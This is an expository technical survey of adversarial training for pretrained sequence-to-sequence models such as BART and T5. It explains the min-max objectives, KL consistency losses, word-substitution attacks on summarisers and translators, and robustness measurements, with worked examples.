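# Adversarial training of pretrained sequence-to-sequence models with perturbed inputs and outputs

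## Encoder-decoder models, fine-tuning and adversarial samples

Adversarial training means training a neural network on slightly altered inputs, with each alteration chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and later applied it to models that generate one text from another, such as summarisers, translation systems and chatbots. The output of these models can get worse when the input changes in ways a human reader would barely notice.

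In *Precisely the Point*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BART, a model from Facebook AI, to summarise news articles from XSum, a dataset with very short summaries. One article reports a crash near the Yorkshire village of Tockwith. Police believed that the aeroplane had suffered engine failure, and a sergeant praised piloting that resulted in "no injuries". BART wrote that a light aircraft had crashed into a field and nobody was hurt. After two words in the article were changed, "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" and "injuries" to "accident", BART wrote that two aeroplanes had crashed, one of them "landing safely on its roof".

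The two swaps change the article's meaning somewhat, although Wu and colleagues hold that they do not. The plural hints at a second aircraft, and "no accident" is not the same as "no injuries". Still, the roof has no basis in either version. *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2018) gives a clearer example, using a translation model trained from scratch. Replacing the Chinese word "bupa" with its synonym "buwei" (both can mean "be not afraid of") changed the English output from people who "are not afraid of difficulties" in building a Go program to people who are not afraid to build one.

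### From tokens to probabilities

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a Google model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the paper's baseline model) that the model learns during training. Ideally, similar words end up with similar lists. The vocabulary is discrete and has no token halfway between "injuries" and "accident", but embeddings are continuous, so the network can process any list of 768 numbers, even one that belongs to no token.

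The encoder processes the whole input at once. Its layers use self-attention, which replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors from across the sequence. For example, the vector for "aeroplane" includes some information from "engine failure" when both are in the input. Changing one word therefore also changes the vectors for all the others.

The decoder writes the output one token at a time. At each step it combines the encoder's vectors with the tokens written so far and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest procedure is to append the most probable token and repeat. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a small shift in probabilities that changes one token can also change the rest of the output. For example, BART's two summaries of the Tockwith crash differ from the first word, which is "A" in one and "Two" in the other.

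### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BART and T5 are first pretrained to repair damaged text and are then fine-tuned. The pretraining needs no human labels because the original text is the answer. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced stretches of text with single mask symbols, shuffled the sentences, and trained the model to write out the original document. For the large version, they masked 30% of the tokens and used 160 GB of news, books, stories and web text. T5's task takes less computation. Raffel and colleagues drop 15% of the tokens and train the decoder to write only the missing ones. For example, they remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", leave a distinct placeholder in each gap, and train the decoder to write each placeholder followed by the words it replaced.

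Pretraining on corrupted text may not prepare a model for a couple of adversarial word swaps. The corruption is random, and a mask symbol or placeholder usually shows where it occurred. An adversarial change looks like ordinary text, and an attacker chooses it for its effect on the model.

The benefit of pretraining depends on the task. Raffel and colleagues compared their pretrained T5 baseline with the same network trained on each task from scratch. Pretraining raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.04 to 27.65 for English–Romanian, but only from 39.77 to 39.82 for English–French, where training data are plentiful. Much of the research on adversarial training for encoder-decoder models used translation systems trained from scratch, so its results may not apply to a fine-tuned BART, which starts from pretrained weights.

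Fine-tuning continues the training on input-output pairs for one task, for instance an article $x$ and a reference summary $y$ written by a person. Its usual loss is the negative log-likelihood:

$$L(x, y, \theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_t$ for the correct token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that position adds 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one of 0.01 adds 4.61. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this sum.

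During training, the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ come from the reference, not from the model's own output, a practice called teacher forcing. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, call this decoder input $z$, which is the reference shifted one place to the right, with a start symbol at the front. When the model has to predict "crashed", the decoder already has every correct word before it. At inference there is no reference, so the decoder input is whatever the model has generated so far, including its mistakes. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation*, attribute low-quality text on unfamiliar inputs to this mismatch, known as exposure bias.

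Adversarial training can also perturb the decoder input, $z$. The result is loosely called "perturbed outputs", but the tokens that the model must predict stay unchanged.

### Gradients on the input and the min-max objective

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights measures how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Backpropagation, which computes this gradient, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, with the weights held fixed. This second gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the embeddings raises the loss fastest.

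For an input of only two numbers with loss gradient (3, 4), a step of length 0.1 along the gradient is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the loss by about 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. A step of the same length at right angles to the gradient, (0.08, −0.06), leaves the loss about the same. Random noise acts mostly like the second step, because in many dimensions an average noise vector is nearly at right angles to the gradient. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) makes this point and tests it on film reviews, using classifiers first pretrained as language models. Every adversarial method beat every random-noise control.

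In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why small perturbations can greatly change a model's output. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though each change stays small. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same to hold. For text, the perturbation's total Euclidean length is usually limited instead, so the shift grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. For an input of 512 tokens with 768 numbers each, $\sqrt{n}$ is still more than 600.

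Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single objective with one optimisation nested in another. Wu and colleagues adapted it to BART in AdvSeq, their fine-tuning method:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta_x\| \le \epsilon,\; \|\delta_y\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta_x,\; y+\delta_y,\; \theta) \Big]$$

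In this formula, $\delta_x$ is a perturbation of the encoder's input embeddings and $\delta_y$ is a perturbation of the decoder's. The length $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training pairs. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbations within the radius that maximize the loss. The outer step then keeps those perturbations fixed and updates the weights to reduce that loss. The next round needs new perturbations because the old ones were chosen for the previous weights.

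If the inner step found the true maximum, a low loss would guarantee that no perturbation within the radius could produce a higher one. In practice the search is approximate. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that gradient search comes close to the worst case for image classifiers, but the same may not hold for text.

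Another problem for language is that almost all vectors within the radius match no word, so a low worst-case loss there does not guarantee that the model will handle a real word such as "aeroplanes". Substituting real words avoids this problem, but training still treats the original output as correct. This is reasonable for a tiny perturbation vector, but whether it is reasonable for a substituted word depends on the word.

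### Comparing output distributions

The loss in AdvSeq also includes a consistency loss, a penalty on the difference between the model's output probabilities for the original and for the perturbed example. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 as the first word of a summary, with 0.1 for everything else, and a perturbation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.311, and Wu and colleagues add the two directions together, for a total of about 0.54. KL divergence compares the model's predictions only with each other, so it is zero whenever the two distributions are identical, even if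 the model makes the same mistake on both inputs.

### Scores for generated text

Judging the finished text takes other tools, and most experiments in this field rely on a handful of automatic scores.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU | How many of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the reference; the standard score for translation |
| ROUGE | Overlap between a summary and the reference, in single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest shared subsequence (ROUGE-L) |
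| FactCC | A trained classifier's judgement of whether the source text supports the summary |
| QuestEval | Whether questions about the content get matching answers from the summary and the source |
| PARENT | For text written from a table of facts, how well the output matches both the table and the reference |
| Perplexity | The exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token; lower is better |

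Wu and colleagues use ROUGE to measure informativeness, or whether a summary contains the content that matters. For faithfulness, or whether the input supports the summary, they report both FactCC and QuestEval because earlier work had found such scores unreliable. ROUGE can also miss errors because it measures word overlap, and a summary that turns one crash into two can keep most of the reference's words. They measure the damage from a perturbation as the relative decrease in score, so a ROUGE-L score that drops from 40 to 36 has lost 10%.

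### Resistance and clean quality

Researchers use adversarial training for two purposes, which papers often conflate. One is robustness, meaning that the output stays good when the input changes slightly. The other is better output on unperturbed inputs. Here the perturbations used in training serve as regularisation, to keep the model from overfitting its training examples.

Adversarial training sometimes improves both accuracy on clean inputs and resistance to adversarial ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks from scratch to recognise handwritten digits, and adversarial training cut the error from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean digits and from 89.4% to 17.9% on adversarial digits. But neither gain implies the other. For example, a model that writes the same sentence for every input is unaffected by perturbed inputs, but its output is useless.

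Miyato and colleagues proposed training against embedding perturbations purely as regularisation, not as a defence against attackers. They reasoned that someone who can only type words presumably has no access to the embedding layer. With a variant based on KL divergence, their error on film reviews fell from 7.39% to 5.91%. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* that robustness and generalisation are "different concepts", and that the goal in language processing is good performance on unperturbed test data. They warn that adversarial training can lower accuracy on those data.

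According to Wu and colleagues, BART writes unfaithful and uninformative text partly because it is too sensitive to its input, so making it more robust to altered inputs should also improve ordinary summaries. Testing this causal claim requires scores on both altered and clean inputs, but even gains on both would not show that greater robustness caused the improvement in ordinary summaries.

### From images to pretrained generators

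Adversarial training spread from image classification to text classification and then to text generation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that barely perceptible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Theorists still study the image problem, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Goodfellow and colleagues made training on such examples practical in 2014 with a fast one-step method, and Miyato and colleagues applied it to text classification in 2016 by perturbing embeddings instead of words. Work on translation in 2018 and 2019 used models trained from scratch. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) used gradients to find damaging edits to the input, while Cheng and colleagues used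 random perturbations the same year. In 2019 Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono, in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, added gradient-based perturbations to the embeddings of both encoder and decoder, and Cheng and colleagues replaced words in the inputs to both. Lee and colleagues applied gradient-based perturbations to a pretrained T5 in 2020, but used them to create wrong answers that the model learned to distinguish from right ones, rather than to train it to withstand perturbations. Wu and colleagues worked on the robustness of pretrained generators in 2022, after finding that small input changes reduced the quality of fine-tuned BART's output in summarisation, table-to-text generation and dialogue.

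## How sensitive a fine-tuned model is to small input changes

A summary should change when the facts in its source change, so a different output does not by itself show that a model is fragile. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) replaces terms in radiology reports, such as "substantial" with "small", and tests whether the summaries written for patients carry over the new terms. A summariser that kept writing "substantial" after the replacement would be giving a stable but incorrect output.

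### Telling fragility from changed meaning

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) require an adversarial change to preserve the meaning of the model's input (the source) and destroy the meaning of its output (the target). They worked with translation models trained from scratch, but the criterion applies to any encoder-decoder model.

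To measure the damage to the output, they score how similar two translations are to the reference. If the model's translation of the original input scores $s$ and its translation of the perturbed input scores $\hat{s}$, the relative score decrease is

$$d_{tgt} = \frac{s - \hat{s}}{s}$$

or zero if the perturbed input gives an equal or better translation. Dividing by the original score allows comparison between languages, because French–English translations start from higher scores than Czech–English ones and have further to fall.

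A second score, $s_{src}$, measures how similar the perturbed input is to the original, from 0 to 1. The attack's success is measured by the sum $s_{src} + d_{tgt}$. A sum above 1 means that the output's loss, $d_{tgt}$, is larger than the input's, $1 - s_{src}$. For example, an edit with $s_{src} = 0.9$ and $d_{tgt} = 0.25$ scores 1.15, but an edit with the same $d_{tgt}$ and $s_{src} = 0.7$ scores 0.95.

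The result depends on how one measures similarity. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different) to 5 (same meaning, both well formed). Of the automatic scores they compared, chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, agreed best with these ratings. Its correlation with the French ratings was 0.586, against 0.415 for BLEU. Even chrF matches the ratings only loosely, and other measures have problems too. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that counting edits makes a harmless paraphrase look like a large change, while a semantic similarity score depends on the embedding model that computes it.

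Michel and colleagues then compared three gradient-guided attacks that each replaced three words per sentence. Each example below changes one word of "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"). The scores are for French–English translation with a Transformer that, like BART, splits words into pieces.

| Allowed replacements | Example for "Pourquoi" | Source similarity | Target decrease | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
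| Any word | "construisant" (building) | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| One of the ten nearest words in embedding space | "interrogez" (interrogate) | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| The same word with letters swapped | "Puorquoi" | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

They ran the attacks on twelve combinations of model and language. Letter swaps scored above 1 in all twelve, unrestricted replacement in one, and nearest-neighbour replacement in none. By this measure, most word-replacement attacks damaged the input more than the output. The measure favours letter swaps, however, because a scrambled word keeps most of its character sequences, while a true synonym may keep none. Under METEOR, a score that recognises synonyms, nearest-neighbour replacements were closer to the original than letter swaps in Czech and German, but not in French. Even so, replacements such as "interrogate" for "why" are not synonyms.

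### The attack on fine-tuned BART

Wu and colleagues also used nearest-neighbour swaps when they tested BART. They fine-tuned it in the standard way on three tasks and took 2,000 test samples from each: news summaries from XSum, short biographies written from tables of facts (WIKIPERSON), and replies in conversations between speakers with stated personas (Dialogue NLI). The attack on each sample ran as follows:

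1. Delete each input word in turn and measure how much less probable the reference output becomes. Rank the words by this effect.
2. Starting with the most influential word, try its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. After each trial swap, generate a new output and compute its BLEU against the reference.
3. Keep the first swap that lowers BLEU and move on to the next word. If none of the ten does, leave the word alone.
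4. Stop when BLEU reaches zero, when the edit distance from the original input exceeds 30, or when no words remain.

Every score got worse. The last column below is recomputed from the raw scores.

| Task | Score | Original input | Attacked input | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | ROUGE-L | 35.96 | 32.83 | −8.7% |
| | FactCC | 16.74 | 14.18 | −15.3% |
| | QuestEval | 43.46 | 41.20 | −5.2% |
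| Table-to-text | PARENT precision | 57.61 | 54.01 | −6.2% |
| | PARENT recall | 97.54 | 93.17 | −4.5% |
| | PARENT F-1 | 71.56 | 67.19 | −6.1% |
| Dialogue | Perplexity of the reference reply (lower is better) | 10.30 | 12.01 | +16.6% |
| | How often a reply consistent with the conversation ranks first | 37.64 | 35.62 | −5.4% |

Some of the paper's percentages are inconsistent. QuestEval falls by 5.67% in the text but by 5.20% in the table, and the raw scores match the table's figure. The text also gives 5.67% as the rise in the perplexity of consistent replies, but the increase from 22.08 to 22.75 is 3.0%.

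Percentage changes in different scores are not comparable. FactCC's 15.3% drop is only 2.56 points, because its starting score was very low. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so its 16.6% rise corresponds to an increase in that loss from 2.33 to 2.49, or about 7%.

### How much of the drop is fragility

Some of the swaps changed the meaning of the input. For XSum, Wu and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each modified sentence was consistent with the original, and the average score was 83.6 out of 100. If this means that about one modified sentence in six changed its meaning, an article with three modified sentences would have roughly a 42% chance of containing at least one such change. Those articles could account for the entire drop in ROUGE-L by losing 7.5 points each. Adding the scores as Michel and colleagues do gives 0.92 with ROUGE-L and 0.99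 with FactCC, both below 1. This comparison is only rough because an entailment score does not measure similarity.

The problem is worse for table-to-text generation, where almost any swap changes a fact, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. One attack renamed the musician Adam Darski "Damien", moved his birthday from June to April and changed his band from Behemoth to Dream. BART correctly copied all three changes into its biography. But the PARENT metric compares the output with the reference as well as the table, and the reference describes the original Darski, so copying the changes can lower the score. BART also invented details about the band, but it had done so with the original table too, writing that Behemoth was founded by Darski's "father Jan Darski and his brother Jan Darski".

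Other cases are real failures. In an article about China's first internet court, the attack deleted "Hangzhou" from the court's name and changed "trial" to "experiment" and "people" to "public". BART's output then placed the court in South Korea, although the article still mentioned Hangzhou, Beijing and China.

The attack also searches for failures, so its results do not estimate how often BART fails on ordinary input. It keeps a swap only if BLEU falls, and ROUGE-L measures much the same overlap with the reference, so a fall in ROUGE-L is almost guaranteed. FactCC and QuestEval are better evidence because the search does not target them directly. They also compare the new summary with the modified article, so an accurate summary of a changed article should not score lower. There is no control with random swaps to show how much of the damage comes from the search.

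The published attack algorithm skips samples whose original output has a BLEU below 0.5. If BLEU runs from 0 to 1 here, this rule would leave most XSum articles unmodified, which would reduce the average drop and could make the attack look weaker than it is. If BLEU runs from 0 to 100, the rule would have little effect.

The automatic scores are noisy too. In another experiment in the same paper, standard fine-tuned BART has a FactCC of 23.64 on unmodified XSum articles, almost 7 points above the 16.74 in this test. That gap is more than twice the drop caused by the attack, so the absolute level of FactCC is not very informative. The drop is still meaningful because the test scores the same 2,000 articles before and after the attack, and Wu and colleagues found the drop statistically significant.

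Averages can also hide the most important errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a summary can stay similar overall while one name, number or conclusion changes. They therefore compare the outputs for clean and perturbed inputs segment by segment, focusing on the segments whose meaning changes most.

### Changing a single word

A later attack avoids some of these problems. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuned BART and other pretrained summarisers. Their attack picks the input word that receives the most attention from the decoder, excluding names of people and places. BART then proposes ten words that fit the context, and the attack chooses the one whose embedding lies closest to the direction that makes the reference summary less probable.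 The attack does not generate a summary to check whether the swap worked, so the drop in score is not simply the result of selecting successful swaps.

Chen and colleagues changed one word per input in Gigaword, a dataset of short news texts with headline-like summaries, and 5% of tokens in the longer CNN/DailyMail articles. On Gigaword, a BART variant trained with altered decoder inputs lost 4.01 ROUGE-1 points, about 10% of its score. On CNN/DailyMail, a variant fine-tuned with random noise lost 7.33 points of average ROUGE, about 21%. They conclude that models are more vulnerable on short inputs, where each word matters more. That is plausible, but these scores can't confirm it because the number of changed words differed so much between the two datasets.

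Three PhD students rated 100 samples for whether the text made sense. The attack lowered the average rating from 4.4 to 4.1 out of 5 on Gigaword and from 4.4 to 4.0 on CNN/DailyMail. These ratings show that the attacked texts were readable, but not that they kept the original meaning. Automatic similarity scores between the original and attacked texts were 0.96 and 0.94, respectively, but changing one word in a long article barely affects such a score.

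Individual cases vary a good deal:

- "Government" became "party" in a sentence about Barack Obama asking voters to support his government's economic policies. BART wrote that he was urging them to back the "gop", the opposing party. This is a clear failure.
- "Wildfire" became "bonfire", and the summary also had a bonfire. That follows the input, but the summary put the Idaho fire near a ski resort in California.
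- "Spokesman" became "spokesperson", and "philippine president may need heart surgery" became "ramos may need heart surgery". Ramos was the president, so the new summary is less explicit but still true.

Chen and colleagues examined 50 summaries that had got worse to find a cause. The replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals. Word associations also mattered. The word "party" occurs with "gop" six times as often as "government" does. BART seems to have relied on a familiar word pairing instead of the input sentence.

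### Random errors and larger models

Ordinary users make random mistakes, so tests with random noise come closer to measuring the effect of those mistakes. Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, inserted web addresses, emojis, lines of code or unrelated sentences between the sentences of a document. The article stayed intact, so a good summary should not have changed, but fine-tuned versions of PEGASUS, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, lost up to 12 ROUGE-1 points. When half of the input was code, one model summarised 62 XSum articles as "All images are copyrighted.", up from 7 without the noise. That sentence was the reference summary for 39 training articles. Models with 500 million parameters were not generally more robust than those with 50 million. These insertions are large, though, and quite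 different from changing a word.

For typing errors in translation, newer models are far more robust. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped two adjacent letters in a growing share of the input words and scored the output with COMET, a trained model that rates translations. From the rate of decline they estimated how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error. These are their results for English–French:

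| System | Parameters | Training | COMET, clean input | Points lost with every word misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | From scratch, one language pair | 87.74 | 71.02 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | Translations across 202 languages | 88.11 | 21.81 |
| Tower | 7 billion | Pretrained language model, then tuned for translation | 88.79 | 18.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 88.83 | 4.46 |

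The four systems are almost equal on clean text, so clean quality does not predict robustness. None of the three open systems was trained specifically for robustness. Size does not fully explain the differences either. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB was almost as robust as the large one, while M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because the systems differ in size, data and architecture as well.

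Real text has far fewer errors. About 2.2% of English words in a set of Reddit posts are misspelled. At that rate, by the estimates in the table, OPUS would lose about 1.5 points and GPT-3.5 about 0.1. Peters and Martins also translated real social media posts and manually corrected versions of them. From English to German, the errors lowered OPUS's score by 6.54 points on a quality metric that needs no reference translation, compared with 2.73 for NLLB and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. The models rank in the same order on these natural errors as on the artificial ones.

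In some families of recent language models, larger models handle typos better. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 pretrained decoder-only models on translation, reasoning and other tasks. With typos in 10% of words, Google's Gemma lost 9.9% of its score at 1 billion parameters, 5.7% at 4 billion and 3.7% at 12 billion. Alibaba's Qwen showed no such trend, losing 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from its smallest model to its largest. Further training to follow instructions raised scores on clean input but did not make the models more robust.

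Larger models are still sensitive to changes in wording. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace words with synonyms in three question-answering tests, then ran 23 models on the reworded tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points when only the sentence structure changed. Larger models lost more on MMLU and less on the other two tests. The MMLU trend is partly an artefact, since the smallest models already scored near chance and could not drop much further. One with a billion parameters scored 25.7% on questions with four options.

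Some of these synonyms also changed the meaning. One question asks for Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, and the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a person who knew the theory hesitate.

In *Brittlebench* (2026), changing individual words lowered the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest commercial models, about as much as those of open-weight models. Paraphrases written by a language model lowered scores much less and sometimes raised those of open-weight models. One possible reason is that a free paraphrase can keep to common words, while word-by-word substitution often introduces rarer ones, as it did in the attacked inputs that Chen and colleagues examined.

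## Building adversarial samples by shifting embeddings

AdvGrad, one of AdvSeq's two methods for building adversarial samples, adds a small vector to the embedding of every token in the encoder's and decoder's inputs. The text stays the same, but the vector shifts each embedding in a direction that changes the model's predictions. In the large version of BART, for example, it slightly changes the 1,024 numbers that represent the word "aeroplane".

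### One step along the gradient

Wu and colleagues build a new perturbation each time a training example comes up:

1. Start with a random perturbation $\delta$, whose entries are random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01.
2. Run the model on the original and the perturbed embeddings and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to find $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
4. Divide $g$ by its length, which leaves only its direction, and move $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in that direction.
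5. If $\delta$ is now longer than the perturbation radius $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$. This operation is a projection, written $\Pi_\epsilon$.

In symbols, the new perturbation is

$$\delta' = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(\delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right), \qquad \Pi_{\epsilon}(v) = v \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|}\right)$$

Gradients can be large for one example and tiny for another. Dividing by the length gives both examples a step of the same size.

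Suppose the perturbation starts at zero and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\epsilon$ to 0.2. The gradient's direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the step is (0.24, 0.32), with length 0.4. Projection onto the radius of 0.2 halves the step to (0.12, 0.16). To a first approximation, the loss rises by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.0, which is the radius times the length of the gradient. No perturbation within the radius gives a larger first-order rise.

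The step is twice as long as the radius, so it reaches the boundary from any starting point inside. If the perturbation starts at zero, a step of 4 would give the same result as a step of 0.4. The step size matters when the start is random, because it determines how much of the initial perturbation remains after projection.

Wu and colleagues compute the encoder's and the decoder's perturbations separately. They acknowledge that this ignores how the two interact, and suggest that a joint search might do better.

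### Why the search needs a random start

A zero start makes the arithmetic simple, but it would not work with AdvGrad's own loss. As printed in the paper, that loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(y_t \mid y_{<t}+\delta_y,\, x+\delta_x),\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Only this second term contains the perturbations, so the likelihood term contributes nothing to $g$. The search therefore looks for a change in the model's predictions, whether or not the change makes them worse. A shift that made BART more confident of the correct word would count too.

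KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when nothing has changed. An unperturbed input is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to shift the embedding. For example, if the model gives a word a probability of 0.90, a shift to 0.89 produces a KL divergence of about 0.0005, and a shift to 0.91 produces about 0.0006.

In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) solved this problem for image classifiers by taking a tiny random step before computing the gradient. Near its minimum at zero perturbation, the divergence is roughly quadratic and rises much faster in some directions than in others. Suppose it is $\frac{1}{2}(9a^2 + b^2)$ for a perturbation $(a, b)$, so its gradient is $(9a, b)$. A random start of (0.01, 0.01) is 45 degrees away from the steepest direction, but the gradient there, (0.09, 0.01), is only about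 6 degrees away. Repeating the calculation would bring the direction closer still, although more repetitions did not substantially improve their results. They then discard the random start and scale the gradient to length $\epsilon$.

AdvGrad keeps the random start and adds the gradient step to it. Each entry of the start is a random number between −0.01 and 0.01, with a typical size of 0.00577. An input of 100 tokens has 102,400 entries, so the start has a length of about 0.00577 × √102,400 = 1.85, more than nine times the radius of 0.2. AdvGrad adds a step of length 0.4 and shrinks the sum to the radius, so the gradient step contributes a length of only about 0.04 to the final perturbation. For a 400-token article, it contributes about 0.02. If the code follows the published algorithm, most of each perturbation is noise.

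*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses the same projected step to fine-tune pretrained classifiers, but divides the random start by the square root of the number of entries, so its length is about 0.58 times the radius regardless of text length. With this start and AdvGrad's step size and radius, the gradient component would be about 0.19 out of 0.2.

### How much direction matters

A perturbation that is mostly noise can still be far more harmful than pure noise, because pure noise has only a small component along any given direction. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1. No direction is special, so the squared component along any given direction averages $1/n$, and the component's typical size is $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 100 tokens with 1,024 numbers each, $n$ is 102,400 and the typical size is 1/320.

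If a step along the gradient raises the loss by 1.0, a random step of the same length typically changes it by only about 0.003 and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. By this measure, even the diluted perturbation above is much closer to the gradient than to noise, because its component along the gradient is about a fifth of its length, nearly 70 times the typical share for a random vector.

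Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's answer, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between their classes is not too curved. If an attacker can search only a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the perturbation must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as large as the smallest one, which helps explain why a rough search can still do damage.

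The 1/320 figure applies to a loss that has a slope at the original input, such as the likelihood loss. KL divergence has zero slope there, so the comparison depends on curvature. The divergence from a random perturbation is, on average, proportional to the average curvature over all directions, while the divergence from the worst perturbation is proportional to the highest curvature. Noise is therefore much weaker than the attack when a few directions have much higher curvature than the rest, but almost as strong when curvature is similar in all directions.

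In practice, training with random noise gives a good part of the benefit of adversarial training. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues compared random and adversarial perturbations on image classifiers trained from scratch. Wu and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for pretrained BART. Their noise baseline is R3F, which adds random noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning.

| Task | Measure | No perturbation | Random | Gradient-based |
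|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Error, % | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Error, % | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| News summaries (XSum), BART | ROUGE-L | 36.88 | 37.24 | 37.81 |

Noise achieves about 40% to 60% of the improvement in all three rows. The BART comparison is the least controlled, because AdvGrad penalizes random perturbations in its first loss and then adds another penalty for gradient-based ones. AdvGrad's advantage over R3F could come partly from the extra penalty.

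### One limit for the sequence or one for each token

AdvGrad's radius limits the total perturbation across the whole sequence, and the tokens with the largest gradients move furthest. The alternative is to set a separate limit for each token.

Published descriptions of the same translation method differ on how to normalize the gradient. Sato and colleagues divide each token's gradient by the length of the whole sequence's gradient. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, say they follow that work, but their formula divides each token's gradient by its own length. Both groups trained their translation models from scratch and used a radius of 1.

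The difference is large. Consider two tokens with gradients of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), so that the first affects the loss ten times as much as the second:

| | One limit for the sequence | One limit per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the first token | 0.995 | 1 |
| Shift of the second token | 0.0995 | 1 |
| Total length | 1 | 1.41 |
| First-order rise in loss | 5.02 | 5.50 |

Per-token scaling moves an unimportant token as far as an important one. It raises the loss more here only because the perturbation is longer overall. If the perturbation were shrunk to a total length of 1, it would raise the loss by 3.89. The gap in total length also grows with the number of tokens. At 100 tokens, a per-token radius of 1 gives a perturbation ten times as long as a sequence radius of 1, so a radius from one paper may be far too large or too small in another.

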